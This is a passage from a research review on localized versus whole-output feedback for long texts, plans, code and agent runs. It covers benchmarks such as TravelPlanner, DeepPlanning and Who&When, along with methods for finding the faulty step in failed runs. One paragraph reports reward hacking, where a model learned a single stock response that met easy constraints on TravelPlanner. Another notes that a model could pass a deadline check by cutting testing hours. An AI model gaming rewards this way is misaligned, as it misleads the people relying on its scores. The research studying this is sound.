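*SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) studied coherence in summaries written by OpenAI's book-summarization model. When three crowd workers rated the coherence of whole summaries from 1 to 5, their agreement was only 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then showed trained workers two to four sentences at a time, with all the earlier text in view, and asked them to mark specific errors. Agreement on whether a segment contained a coherence error was 0.69. That yes-or-no question is easier than choosing a rating from 1 to 5, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

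Agreement varied greatly by type of error. On the exact words to mark, it was 0.69 for characters who appear without an introduction but only 0.13 for contradictions, and even expert annotators reached only 0.18 for the latter. Local marking with the earlier text in view therefore makes some errors much easier to agree on, but not contradictions, the type most like the error with the hospital's frozen database.

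Ratings of whole summaries correlated more strongly with the number of language errors, such as bad grammar, than with the number of coherence errors. Abrupt changes of scene had almost no effect on the ratings, even though they were one of the clearest differences between the model's summaries and human ones. Reviewers who are asked to judge the whole won't necessarily pay attention to how the parts fit together.

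Chang and colleagues asked annotators to mark confusing passages in GPT-4's book summaries without reading the books themselves, which took about 30 minutes per summary. In one summary, Proctor conducts the wedding of his brother Malcolm and Cynthia. An annotator who remembered that Cynthia was Proctor's mother asked how a mother and son could marry. Summaries built as a tree had fewer errors than running summaries in every category except contradictions, which were about equally common (1.03 and 0.97 per 100 sentences).

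Tree summaries had less than half as many marked errors as running summaries, but annotators preferred them overall only 54% of the time, against 44% for running summaries. Running summaries contained more detail, which some annotators valued more than coherence. Error marks don't record the value of good material, so a model trained only to avoid marked errors might learn to include less.

### Rewards for parts of long texts

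Recent training experiments on long-form writing often favour rewarding parts of a text, as long as the judge can see what comes before each part. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had a model write long texts in steps of up to 2,048 tokens, with four candidates for each step. A larger model scored the candidates, and the system rejected any that contradicted facts recorded from earlier steps. Each training pair matched the best remaining candidate with another for the same step. If the best candidate was weak, the model rewrote it using critiques.

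For texts of 4,000 to 20,000 words, step-level training raised a Llama-based model's quality score from 79.2 to 85.1, compared with 80.9 for DPO on whole responses. With a Qwen-based model, the score rose from 78.1 to 85.4, compared with 78.8 for whole-response DPO. Averaged over all lengths, step-level training scored about three points higher than whole-response DPO. Only the step-level method used the record of facts and the critiques, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local feedback.

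Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, kept more of the training the same. Their model writes a report one segment at a time, following an outline and with all earlier segments in view. A judge model scores each segment for fit with the outline, coherence with the text so far and relevance to the question. The training signal for a candidate is

signal = (its score − average score of the candidates) / standard deviation of their scores

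All eight candidates continue the same text. If their scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a candidate that scores 4.0 gets a signal of +1, even if the previous segment was poor. With a single reward for the whole document, a good segment in a weak report could get a negative signal.

The table shows scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports. For one model, the researchers also used the sum of the segment scores as a single reward.

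| Model | Before training | One reward for the document | Segment scores added up | Separate segment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | Not tested | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | Not tested | 31.2 |

For Qwen3-8B, about a third of the advantage came from scoring the segments individually and the rest from rewarding them separately. The same judge model produced both the rewards and the test scores, although another judge ranked the methods in the same order. Human reviewers also preferred the segment-trained model, giving it a mean rank of 1.84, against 2.41 for document rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model. These ranks are hard to interpret because the mean ranks of three models should add up to 6, but these add up to almost 7.

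When Xu and colleagues removed coherence from the segment scores, Qwen3-32B scored 36.0, no better than with a single document reward. Removing either of the other two criteria lowered the score by a similar amount. Qwen3-8B did best with six segments. With eight or ten, it did about as well as with a single document reward.

As in OpenAI's tree, no reward passes between segments. A paragraph gets no credit for setting up a later argument, and the judge can penalize a contradiction only where it becomes visible. But here the model and the judge both see all the preceding text, and the outline settles much of the structure before writing begins. Segment rewards worked under these conditions, which suggests that rewarding parts separately was not the only cause of the failures on books.

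What a whole-text reward measures also matters. In *From General Reward to Targeted Reward*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained six small models using either a judge's general score or the share of about 15 yes-or-no questions that a reader of the text could answer correctly. Neither reward pointed to a specific part of the text. On a test of how informative long answers are, every model got worse when trained with the general score and better when trained with the questions. Qwen2.5-7B went from 32.4% to 25.7% with the general score and to 35.1% with the questions. The test uses the same kind of questions, which favours the question-based reward.

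*R2-Write* (2026) gives the model local rewards for useful reflection and revision while it writes, but only if a judge finds the final text at least as good as a reference text.

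## Plans and software whose parts must fit together

One impossible connection can make a travel plan worthless, and one mismatch between two functions can stop a program from working, whereas a book summary with one weak paragraph can still be useful. Travel planning offers the clearest measurements, because software can check individual requirements and complete plans separately.

### Scoring requirements and whole plans

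Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, asked language models to plan trips of three, five or seven days. A program checked each plan against eight commonsense constraints, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and against the user's own requirements, such as a budget. Two of their measures were

single-constraint rate = constraints met / constraints checked

final pass rate = plans that meet every constraint / all plans

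Given all the information it needed, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints and 44.3% of the users' requirements. Only 4.4% of its plans met every constraint, and this fell to 0.6% when it had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself.

Much of the gap would arise even if the constraints had nothing to do with one another, so a large gap does not by itself show interaction flaws. If a plan has an independent 80.6% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, it meets all eight 18% of the time (0.806⁸). The actual figure for the commonsense constraints was 15.2%.

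The model met some constraints far more often than others. Its route between cities was reasonable in at least 99% of plans, and it never repeated an attraction. But it kept within the budget in only 25% to 37% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, and respected hotels' minimum stays in 29% to 37%. Xie and colleagues call these two constraints global, because a model has to consider how each choice affects later ones. The model also struggled with house rules such as "no pets", which a reviewer could check from a single booking. It obeyed them in only 32% to 44% of plans.

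### How far newer models have closed the gap

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which models use search tools to write minute-by-minute itineraries. For the commonsense score, a program checks 21 points in eight areas, including opening hours, travel times and whether costs are added correctly. An area counts only if every check in it passes. The personal score is given only if the plan meets all of the user's own requirements. The composite score averages the two, and a plan is fully correct only if both are perfect.

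| Model | Composite score | Fully correct travel plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1 | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 61.5% |

The last row comes from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard of March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower composite score than GPT-5.2 but produced far more plans that a traveller could use. Its plans failed in an average of 1.1 of the eight commonsense areas, compared with 0.9 for GPT-5.2, but its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. Faulty plans from Claude Opus 4.6 failed in about 2.9 areas on average, compared with about 1.4 for those from GPT-5.2. A developer choosing between the two by composite score would have picked GPT-5.2, even though almost two thirds of its plans were wrong.

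Zhang and colleagues also examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 in travel planning and 60 in a shopping task. A single run could contain several errors. The most common error, with 153 cases, was a failure to make the whole plan work. For example, activities overlapped, or the model missed a combination of products and coupons that would have cost less in total. In another 107 cases, the model broke a constraint that the user hadn't stated, as when it booked a flight for four people with only two seats left.

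Developers have released stronger models since March, but newer tests still produce low scores. In *LiveGeo* (2026), published in November, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each got only 8.7% of their multi-day itineraries right. This shows that the gap remains wide on some kinds of trip, but not that planning has become worse, because the tests differ in their tasks and models. All of these results concern evaluation, so none shows what a model would learn from either kind of score.

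### Feedback on the type of failure

*HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used the checks in DeepPlanning to improve an agent by changing only its harness (the instructions, tools and workflow around the model), not its parameters. A program sorted the agent's failures into categories such as impossible timing or an inconsistent route. A stronger model then proposed three edits to the harness, one general and two aimed at the most frequent categories. The system tested all three versions, kept the best and repeated the process.

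With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the composite score for travel rose from 76.5 to 87.8, and the share of fully correct plans rose from 25.0% to 64.4%. Half of the test tasks were also used to choose the edits, which could have inflated the result. But on the 60 unseen tasks, the share of plans with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%.

Naming the type of error seems to explain only part of this gain. In the shopping task, removing the error category from the editor's instructions lowered the composite score from 90.4 to 87.7, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. The editor also had a record of earlier edits and their effects, which helped it avoid repeating failed ideas.

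With a different model, Mistral Medium 3.5, as the agent, the method raised the composite score from 32 to 42 but left the share of fully correct plans at 1.6%. An agent that breaks many constraints can fix several of these violations and still produce an unusable plan.

### Training with partial credit

A developer training a planner by reinforcement learning can give partial credit for each constraint met or reward only complete success. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares both rewards on outputs that must satisfy two constraints. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, a model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both.

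A simplified example suggests why. Suppose a model satisfies the easy constraint 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, independently. The table shows how much its average reward rises if it satisfies one of the constraints one percentage point more often.

| Improvement | Partial credit | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy constraint, 90% to 91% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Hard constraint, 10% to 11% | 0.005 | 0.009 |

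Complete success depends mostly on the hard constraint here, so the all-or-nothing reward favours improving that constraint over the other by nine to one. But if both constraints started at 10%, the same improvement would be worth only 0.001 under the all-or-nothing reward, which is the weak early signal that Emadi described. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also gives cases where partial credit quickly taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Which reward works better depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

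Partial credit can also be easy to exploit. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes early training runs on TravelPlanner in which the reward appeared to improve steadily. But the model had learned to give the same response to every request, because that response reliably met the easy constraints. The original reward gave no credit for hard constraints until a plan met all the easy ones. The researchers changed it so that meeting an easy constraint immediately made the corresponding hard constraint count.

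*DeepTravel* (2025) combines checks of the whole itinerary with local ones. A language model first checks whether the whole trip is feasible in time and place, and any violation sets the reward to 0. The model then compares the itinerary with the information the agent found at each turn, such as train times. The reward is 1 only if every comparison succeeds.

Rewards from automatic checks can also lead to plans that people prefer. *TripScore* (2025) trained planners using only rule-based checks of feasibility, without a language model's scores for quality. The planners' gains also appeared when experts chose between pairs of plans. Feasibility evidently matters a good deal to experts, though this doesn't show that they would catch every flaw the program could, or that the program would catch every flaw they could.

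### Correcting the first wrong move

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tested localized corrections on puzzles with exact rules. They added the corrections to the models' instructions instead of retraining the models. The model writes its plan as a series of small steps in a fixed format, and a simulator finds the first move that breaks a rule. For example, if the model tries to walk east through a wall from the square (3, 4), the simulator supplies the moves allowed there, north and south. The correction becomes a worked example for future puzzles.

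The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3 on 100 new puzzles of each kind. A valid plan breaks no rules, and a successful plan also reaches the goal. In Sokoban, the player has to push a box to a target.

| Puzzle | Valid, before corrections | Valid, after 60 training puzzles | Successful, before | Successful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms joined by a door | 40% | 89% | 33% | 89% |
| Maze | 20% | 40% | 16% | 21% |
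| Sokoban layout without a box | 21% | 63% | 17% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 19% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Stacking blocks | 50% | 68% | 48% | 66% |

In the two-room puzzle, the best alternative method produced valid plans 59% of the time. The model succeeded in only 9% of cases when shown 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar puzzles, but in 89% when given about 2,000 characters of corrections. Most of a complete solution consists of moves that the model may already get right.

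In maze tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, the location of the correction mattered most when the model had no map. Without a map, the model succeeded 30% of the time when its first error was corrected, 18% when its last error was corrected, and 8% when random examples of correct moves were added. With a map, adding random examples worked nearly as well as correcting the first error (51% versus 57%).

The method depends on the checker, at least while it collects corrections. When Kumar and Cohen randomly corrupted half of the simulator's answers, success on the maze fell from 55% to 35%. Success was also 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the answers, even though the simulator still located the error. The hospital has no such simulator for its move to a new database, so a person would have to find the first bad step. The experiment used no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much work that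 would take.

The results also show a limit of correcting single moves. With one box in Sokoban, 46% of plans obeyed the rules but only 20% reached the goal. A legal push can leave the box permanently stuck in a corner, and a correction that lists the legal moves doesn't include this consequence. The corrections did teach the model to avoid some positions from which the goal can't be reached. On the layout without a box, the share of valid plans that entered such a position fell from 50% to 10% after 210 training puzzles. Kumar and Cohen suggest combining the corrections with a search over later moves.

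### Errors that model judges overlooked

Where no simulator exists, a language model can look for wrong steps. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of people doing household tasks, such as making a sandwich, in a simulated home. The models went through each sequence line by line, marked unnecessary or contradictory actions, and listed missing ones. The researchers compared the models' comments with manual annotations of 100 recordings.

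On a single reading, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of its objections were correct. DeepSeek-R1 made no false objections but found only 68%. Another model then revised the sequence and the judge reread it, for up to five rounds, which raised the highest share of errors found to 90%.

The judges had trouble with actions whose purpose depended on distant parts of the sequence. They missed the inefficiency of picking up an object early and using it only much later. They also flagged correct actions, such as placing a plate on a table that already had one, even though the task was to set the table for several people. Hariharan and colleagues conclude that the judges may struggle with long-range dependencies, but they don't report separate detection rates for near and distant errors. The models are also out of date, so the examples show what kinds of errors can occur but are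 weaker evidence of how often they still do.

After three rounds, the judges flagged no further problems in 96.5% of the sequences, though they may have missed errors. The researchers wanted cleaner recordings for training household robots but did not train any robots, so the effect of the cleaner recordings on training is unknown.

### Rubrics for research plans

A research plan is harder to check than a travel plan because trying it out can take months. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without having to carry out the plans it wrote. They scored the plans with rubrics drawn from published papers, whose authors had already learned much of what a good plan needed.

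For each paper, a language model described up to three new ideas. For each idea, it wrote a research goal as the authors might have stated it at the outset, 15 requirements for a good plan, and a reference solution. Another model kept the ten best requirements for each goal and selected one goal per paper. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. To meet its requirements, the method had to run without human help and decide when to stop making changes.

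A frozen copy of the original model graded each new plan using this rubric, which the model in training never saw. For each item, the grader found the relevant part of the plan and listed which of seven general guidelines it violated. These included giving a specific solution, avoiding overlooked flaws and staying consistent with the overall plan. An item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty, and

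rubric score = items with no violations / all items

A plan that satisfied eight of ten items scored 0.8, and this score was the main reward in reinforcement learning. The model soon learned to write longer plans, because these were more likely to cover every item. The researchers therefore limited the length of the final plan but allowed unlimited reasoning beforehand.

Experts in machine learning spent 225 hours evaluating the results. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals, and approved 84% of the rubric items. The training needed no expert labels. In medicine and other fields, a panel of language models scored the trained models' plans 12% to 22% higher, in relative terms, than the original models' plans.

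This is a training result, but the experts judged the plans without carrying them out, so a plan they approved could still fail in the laboratory. The experiment also didn't compare the rubric with the same experts' local comments or overall scores as sources of training data, so it can't show which would make the best use of 225 hours.

### Whether a rubric can detect a contradiction

Rubric items need not refer to a specific part of a plan, and Goel and colleagues combine them into a single number for training. A rubric used this way is a whole-output judgment with a more explicit basis. If a plan loses 0.1 for a missing control group, the training signal doesn't indicate where the control group should have gone.

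Rubric items can test how parts fit together if someone thinks to include such tests. A rubric for the hospital could require that "all tasks finish by Sunday 20:00" and that "no step uses the old database while it is frozen." The consistency guideline is broader, since the grader could use it to object to a contradiction that no rubric item mentions. But the grader applies this guideline to the part of the plan relevant to each item. If no item concerns step 3 or step 8, the grader may never look for the conflict.

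Averaging the items can also rank an unusable plan above a usable one. Suppose the hospital plan satisfies nine items and fails only the one about finishing on time. It scores 0.9, although the hospital couldn't use it. A plan that finishes on time but lacks two minor details scores 0.8. A developer could avoid this ranking by making some items conditions for any reward, as *DeepTravel* does with feasibility. Someone would still have to decide which flaws are fatal, and these are less obvious in a plan for open-ended research than in a train timetable.

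### Passing tests and being accepted

Software projects use automatic tests much like a rubric. A test can run many parts of a program together, so it can catch flaws in how they interact that someone reading a single function would miss. But the maintainers who decide which changes to accept also care whether a change suits the rest of the code.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none was ready to merge. Common problems were too few new tests, poor formatting and low code quality. A larger METR comparison in 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, had maintainers review changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would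 have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

Some of these rejections reflect local faults rather than interaction flaws, such as bad formatting, which a program can detect easily. Duplicating a function from elsewhere in the project is an interaction flaw, because the new code looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the existing function. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review. Both comparisons evaluated agents without training them on the maintainers' verdicts.

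### Code that becomes harder to extend

Even a maintainer who reviews each whole change may miss a problem that builds up over many of them. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SlopCodeBench* by having agents extend their own programs as the requirements grew. The test has 36 projects with 196 checkpoints in total. In one project, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python code. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version has to rework much of the program later.

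The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overcomplicated functions, which they call structural erosion:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each new condition. Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 120 in total, so erosion is 62.5%. The agent then adds conditions to the large function to support another language, which raises its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines. Its mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 75%, even if each added condition is correct and easy to read.

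Erosion rose in 77% of the projects that agents worked through, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code had twice as much erosion, and that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint. The comparison is imperfect because an established project with many contributors differs from a small tool written in a few sessions. Still, the human projects deteriorated less often and more slowly.

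Many of the agents' changes passed only some of their tests. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, counting tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. Agents passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at up to 67.3% of checkpoints. A developer who ran only those tests would have accepted many changes with hidden faults. No agent completed a project without failing a test.

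The share of checkpoints passing the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as projects progressed, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. These results don't show that poor structure caused the later failures, because later requirements may have been harder, and Orlanski and colleagues measured structure separately from correctness. Each checkpoint also began without a record of the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent had to work out the design from the code alone.

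Telling the agents to write clean code improved the first version but didn't slow the deterioration. It also raised the cost by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points on average. An agent trained on judgments of complete projects might learn to choose a better design at the start, but the study tested only instructions, not training. Such training would also face the problem of credit assignment, because the reviewer would have to wait until the last checkpoint to see which early choice caused the trouble.

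### Writing a check for how the parts fit

Localized feedback can cover many of these flaws once somebody writes an explicit check for them. A trip's budget depends on every booking, yet in TravelPlanner it is one item on a list, just like the rule about pets. The hospital could do the same with its overrun:

start time + total duration of all tasks ≤ deadline

The current plan fails this check. Another check could look for steps that write to the old database while it is frozen, and a third could require the plan to name the person who decides whether to restore the old system. A program could run the first check on thousands of plans with very little compute. The other two might need a model to read the steps, but a specific question is easier to answer than a request to find anything wrong.

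This is a strong reply to the claim that localized feedback must miss flaws in how parts interact, and the results on planning support it. With feedback sorted by type of constraint, the share of unseen tasks in which Paul and colleagues' agent produced inconsistent routes fell from 16.7% to 1.7%. *TripScore* shows that training on such checks can also produce plans that experts prefer.

A failed check still doesn't show which task to shorten, and a model could pass it by cutting the hours for testing the new system. Another check would then have to protect those hours.

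Someone also has to notice each kind of flaw before writing a check for it. The hospital's 12 steps form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and nobody would write a check for every one. Designers of travel tests can list the important combinations because the common ways trips go wrong have long been familiar. Software is harder because the quality of a design depends partly on requirements that don't exist yet. At the first checkpoint in the code-search project, it would have been useful to test how easily the design could support Rust, but only someone who knew that Rust was coming could have written that test.

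## Finding the faulty step in failed agent runs and long arguments

An AI agent's work can also fail automatic checks. The agent may have searched the web, edited files or run commands over dozens or hundreds of steps, and the developer's effort then goes into finding the step that caused the failure.

### The decisive-error test

Suppose an agent carries out the hospital's move itself. At step 2, it looks up the number of patient records and copies last year's figure of 40,000, although there are now 60,000. At step 5, it reserves disk space for 40,000 records. At step 9, the export stops because the disk is full. The log shows an error message only at step 9, where the agent did nothing wrong.

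Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a counterfactual test for finding the cause. Take the failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later actions adjust. The mistake was decisive if the run would then succeed:

decisive(t) = 1 if the original run fails and the run with step t corrected succeeds, and 0 otherwise

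If several steps pass the test, the earliest one gets the label. Either correcting step 2 or checking the figure at step 5 would have saved the hospital's move, so step 2 gets the label. The rule resembles the first-error labels used in mathematics, except that the error must also have caused the failure.

The test is less precise than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the later actions are correct. Under that assumption, even a harmless slip passes the test. If the agent had misspelled a file name at step 1 and fixed it at once, a run with step 1 corrected and every later step done properly would succeed. The test could instead let the agent continue as usual after the correction, but then success would depend partly on chance. In practice, annotators imagine the corrected run and decide which mistakes were serious enough to matter.

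### What 184 labels cost

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents answering questions that required web searches and work with files. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and lasted up to 130 steps. The resulting dataset is called Who&When because each label names an agent and a step.

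Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. To learn why a web search failed, for example, they had to visit the pages the agent had opened and check whether the information was there. Even so, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

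| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent at fault but worst for naming the faulty step. On the longest runs, every method found the right step only occasionally, if at all. On the Magentic-One runs, though, the whole-log method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time, which could save a reviewer some reading. All three methods also correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall, which may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve.

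### Newer models and longer runs

In *TRAJDEBUG* (August 2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues tested seven models newer than GPT-4o and added 486 labelled failures, 400 from customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench) and 86 from software projects (SWE-Bench Pro). The three people who labelled each run agreed almost perfectly on the decisive step in the customer-service runs (Fleiss kappa of 0.91) and fairly well in the software runs (0.67), which were four times as long. People can evidently agree on one decisive step far better than reviewers of translations or chatbot answers agree on which words to mark.

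The table shows how often models identified the exact faulty step without seeing the correct answer to the task. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, TrajDebug, which uses the open model Qwen3-235B.

| Failed runs | Number | Average steps | Seven models, asked directly | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 126 | 8.7 | 28.6% to 46.8% | 48.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 49 | 28.7 | 20.4% to 34.7% | 38.8% |
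| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 400 | 29.3 | 41.5% to 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 51.6 | 12.1% to 27.6% | 22.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 51.8 | 14.0% to 32.0% | 26.0% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 100 | 60.0 | 9.0% to 19.0% | 26.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 86 | 119.7 | 7.0% to 17.4% | 24.4% |

Models have improved a good deal since 2025, but they still miss the decisive step in most long runs. Developers have released stronger models than these seven, so the current figures are probably higher. The models did much better on τ²-Bench than on GAIA even though the runs are about equally long, so length isn't the only difficulty.

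The faulty step is hard to find partly because a failed run contains many mistakes. In a sample of 50 failures, Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and only one per run was decisive. A model that can recognize mistakes still has to work out which one was decisive.

TrajDebug looks for the faulty step in three stages. It first looks for steps that conflict with the instructions, the earlier log or themselves, and discards any conflict for which it can't quote both sides. It then groups conflicts over the same fact or instruction, and checks whether the agent later fixed the mistake and whether the mistake had a lasting effect. It drops errors that did no damage, unless fixing them used up more than half of the run. Finally, a model chooses the decisive step from those that remain.

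With the same underlying model, this raised average accuracy from 25.7% to 34.1%. The way TrajDebug shortens the log, keeping nearby steps in full and summarizing distant ones, contributed most to the gain. However, the rule about quotations can cause it to miss errors. If the hospital's agent never opened a page with the current number of records, the log would contain no figure to compare with "40,000", and the first stage would probably miss the error.

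### Visible errors and their origins

A reviewer who marks each step on first reading, without going back, will tend to blame the place where a mistake becomes visible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe this problem for step-by-step reasoning. An ordinary step checker asks only whether a step follows from the problem and the steps before it. They add a second question, whether the step is a sound basis for the one that comes next. This gives two positions:

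first rejection = the earliest step that fails the first check

first exposure = the earliest step that fails either check

They prove that the first exposure never comes after the first rejection and sometimes comes before it, and that no rule using only the first check can always find the first exposure. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, because the first exposure includes the second check. In practice, some evidence about a step appears only after it, so a checker that never looks ahead can't use that evidence.

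The error may not have begun at either position, so Wang and colleagues use the first exposure only as a starting point. Where the two checks disagree, their method, PRO, re-examines the passage in smaller pieces. It then has a model list possible origins of the error and compares them, partly by rewriting steps. They report that PRO consistently outperforms other checkers on general, medical and structured reasoning tasks.

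The second check compares each step only with the next one, so it can miss conflicts between steps that are further apart. In the hospital plan, freezing the old database at step 3 is a good basis for step 4, and the conflict doesn't arise until step 8. Only PRO's last stage, which covers the whole text, could trace that conflict back to the freeze.

In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in agent runs, which they call downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent tried and failed to recover in later steps. Those attempts can look more suspicious than the click. The effect of the error is easy to see but points to the wrong step, whereas in Emadi's theory the signal fades and the effect of an early step becomes too weak to detect.

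Their method, SOAP, has a small language model read the run and uses the model's internal representation of each step. It compares the step with patterns found across many failed runs, on the assumption that most steps are ordinary even when a run fails, and gives unusual steps a high suspicion score. It then passes suspicion back to earlier steps:

final score = own score + γ × average score of later steps, weighted by how much they depend on this one

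The dependence comes from the model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on each earlier passage while processing a later one. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion passes back.

Suppose three steps have scores of 1, 2 and 3. The second contains a wrong search term, and the third is a failed search that depends 90% on the second step and 10% on the first. Without the correction, SOAP would choose the third step. If γ is 0.8, the correction raises the second step's score to 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 and the first's to about 2.7. The third stays at 3 because nothing follows it, so SOAP now chooses the second step.

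With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. The best competing method with the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. The Magentic-One comparison is less certain because each test used only about 29 runs. SOAP learns its patterns without labelled steps, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, so it still needs some annotation.

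### Why scores from different tests can't be compared

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of failures on one benchmark and 27.1% on another. The method learns from labelled failures by comparing the words and word fragments in the faulty step with those in the other steps of the same run. The researchers trained and tested it separately on each benchmark.

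The high score is for Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted a fault into each run and so knew where it was. The low score is for TraceElephant, which contains natural failures. Who&When Pro has about 6 candidate steps per run and TraceElephant about 27, so a random guess is right at least 16% of the time on Who&When Pro but may be right only about 4% of the time on TraceElephant. Who&When Pro also has 6,257 failures for training, while TraceElephant has 218. Who&When Pro seems to be easier in general, because Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, found the right step there about 62% of the time without any special training.

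Inserted faults can also leave traces that natural ones don't have. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, found such traces in data they had made by altering real runs. In one set, a simple rule that checked only for a side effect of the editing found every altered step. They decided not to count results on their artificial failures as evidence about real ones. Their finding doesn't show that Who&When Pro has the same defect, but a high score on inserted faults could partly measure how well a method recognizes the insertion.

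Reported scores can differ even on the same runs. Zhang and colleagues report a step accuracy of 19.1% for random choice on the 126 short Who&When runs, while Zhao and colleagues report 11.9%, probably because they define random choice differently. GPT-4o scored between 12.5% and 13.5% when it read each whole log at once, which is worse than chance by Zhang and colleagues' figure and slightly better by Zhao and colleagues'. The methods Zhao and colleagues tested on these runs scored from 4.8% to 45.2%.

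Accuracy also depends on the underlying model and the information it receives. The CHIEF method found the decisive step in 41.3% of the short runs when Qi and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-235B, but in only 25.9% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on half of the runs. When GPT-4o read one step at a time, it scored 25.5% on these runs if given the correct answer to the task and 15.3% if not. A developer choosing a method would need to test the candidates on the same runs, with the same model and information, preferably using failures from their own agents.

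### When several steps share the blame

When only one step of a failed run is labelled as faulty, other errors go unmarked. Of the 331 non-decisive errors that Qi and colleagues examined, the agent later repaired 62%, and 7% remained but did no harm. The other 31% persisted until the end, which is about two lasting errors per run besides the labelled one. A trainer who rewarded every unlabelled step would teach the agent to repeat these errors.

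Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, object to the decisive-error test because failures in complex tasks often result from several mistakes together, so correcting one may not be enough. They add that annotators usually can't check whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, because they have neither a perfect replacement for the action nor a way to rerun the agent from that point. Under their definition, a step contributes to a failure if it was wrong given what came before, was not corrected later, and helped cause the failure. A label can therefore include any number of steps.

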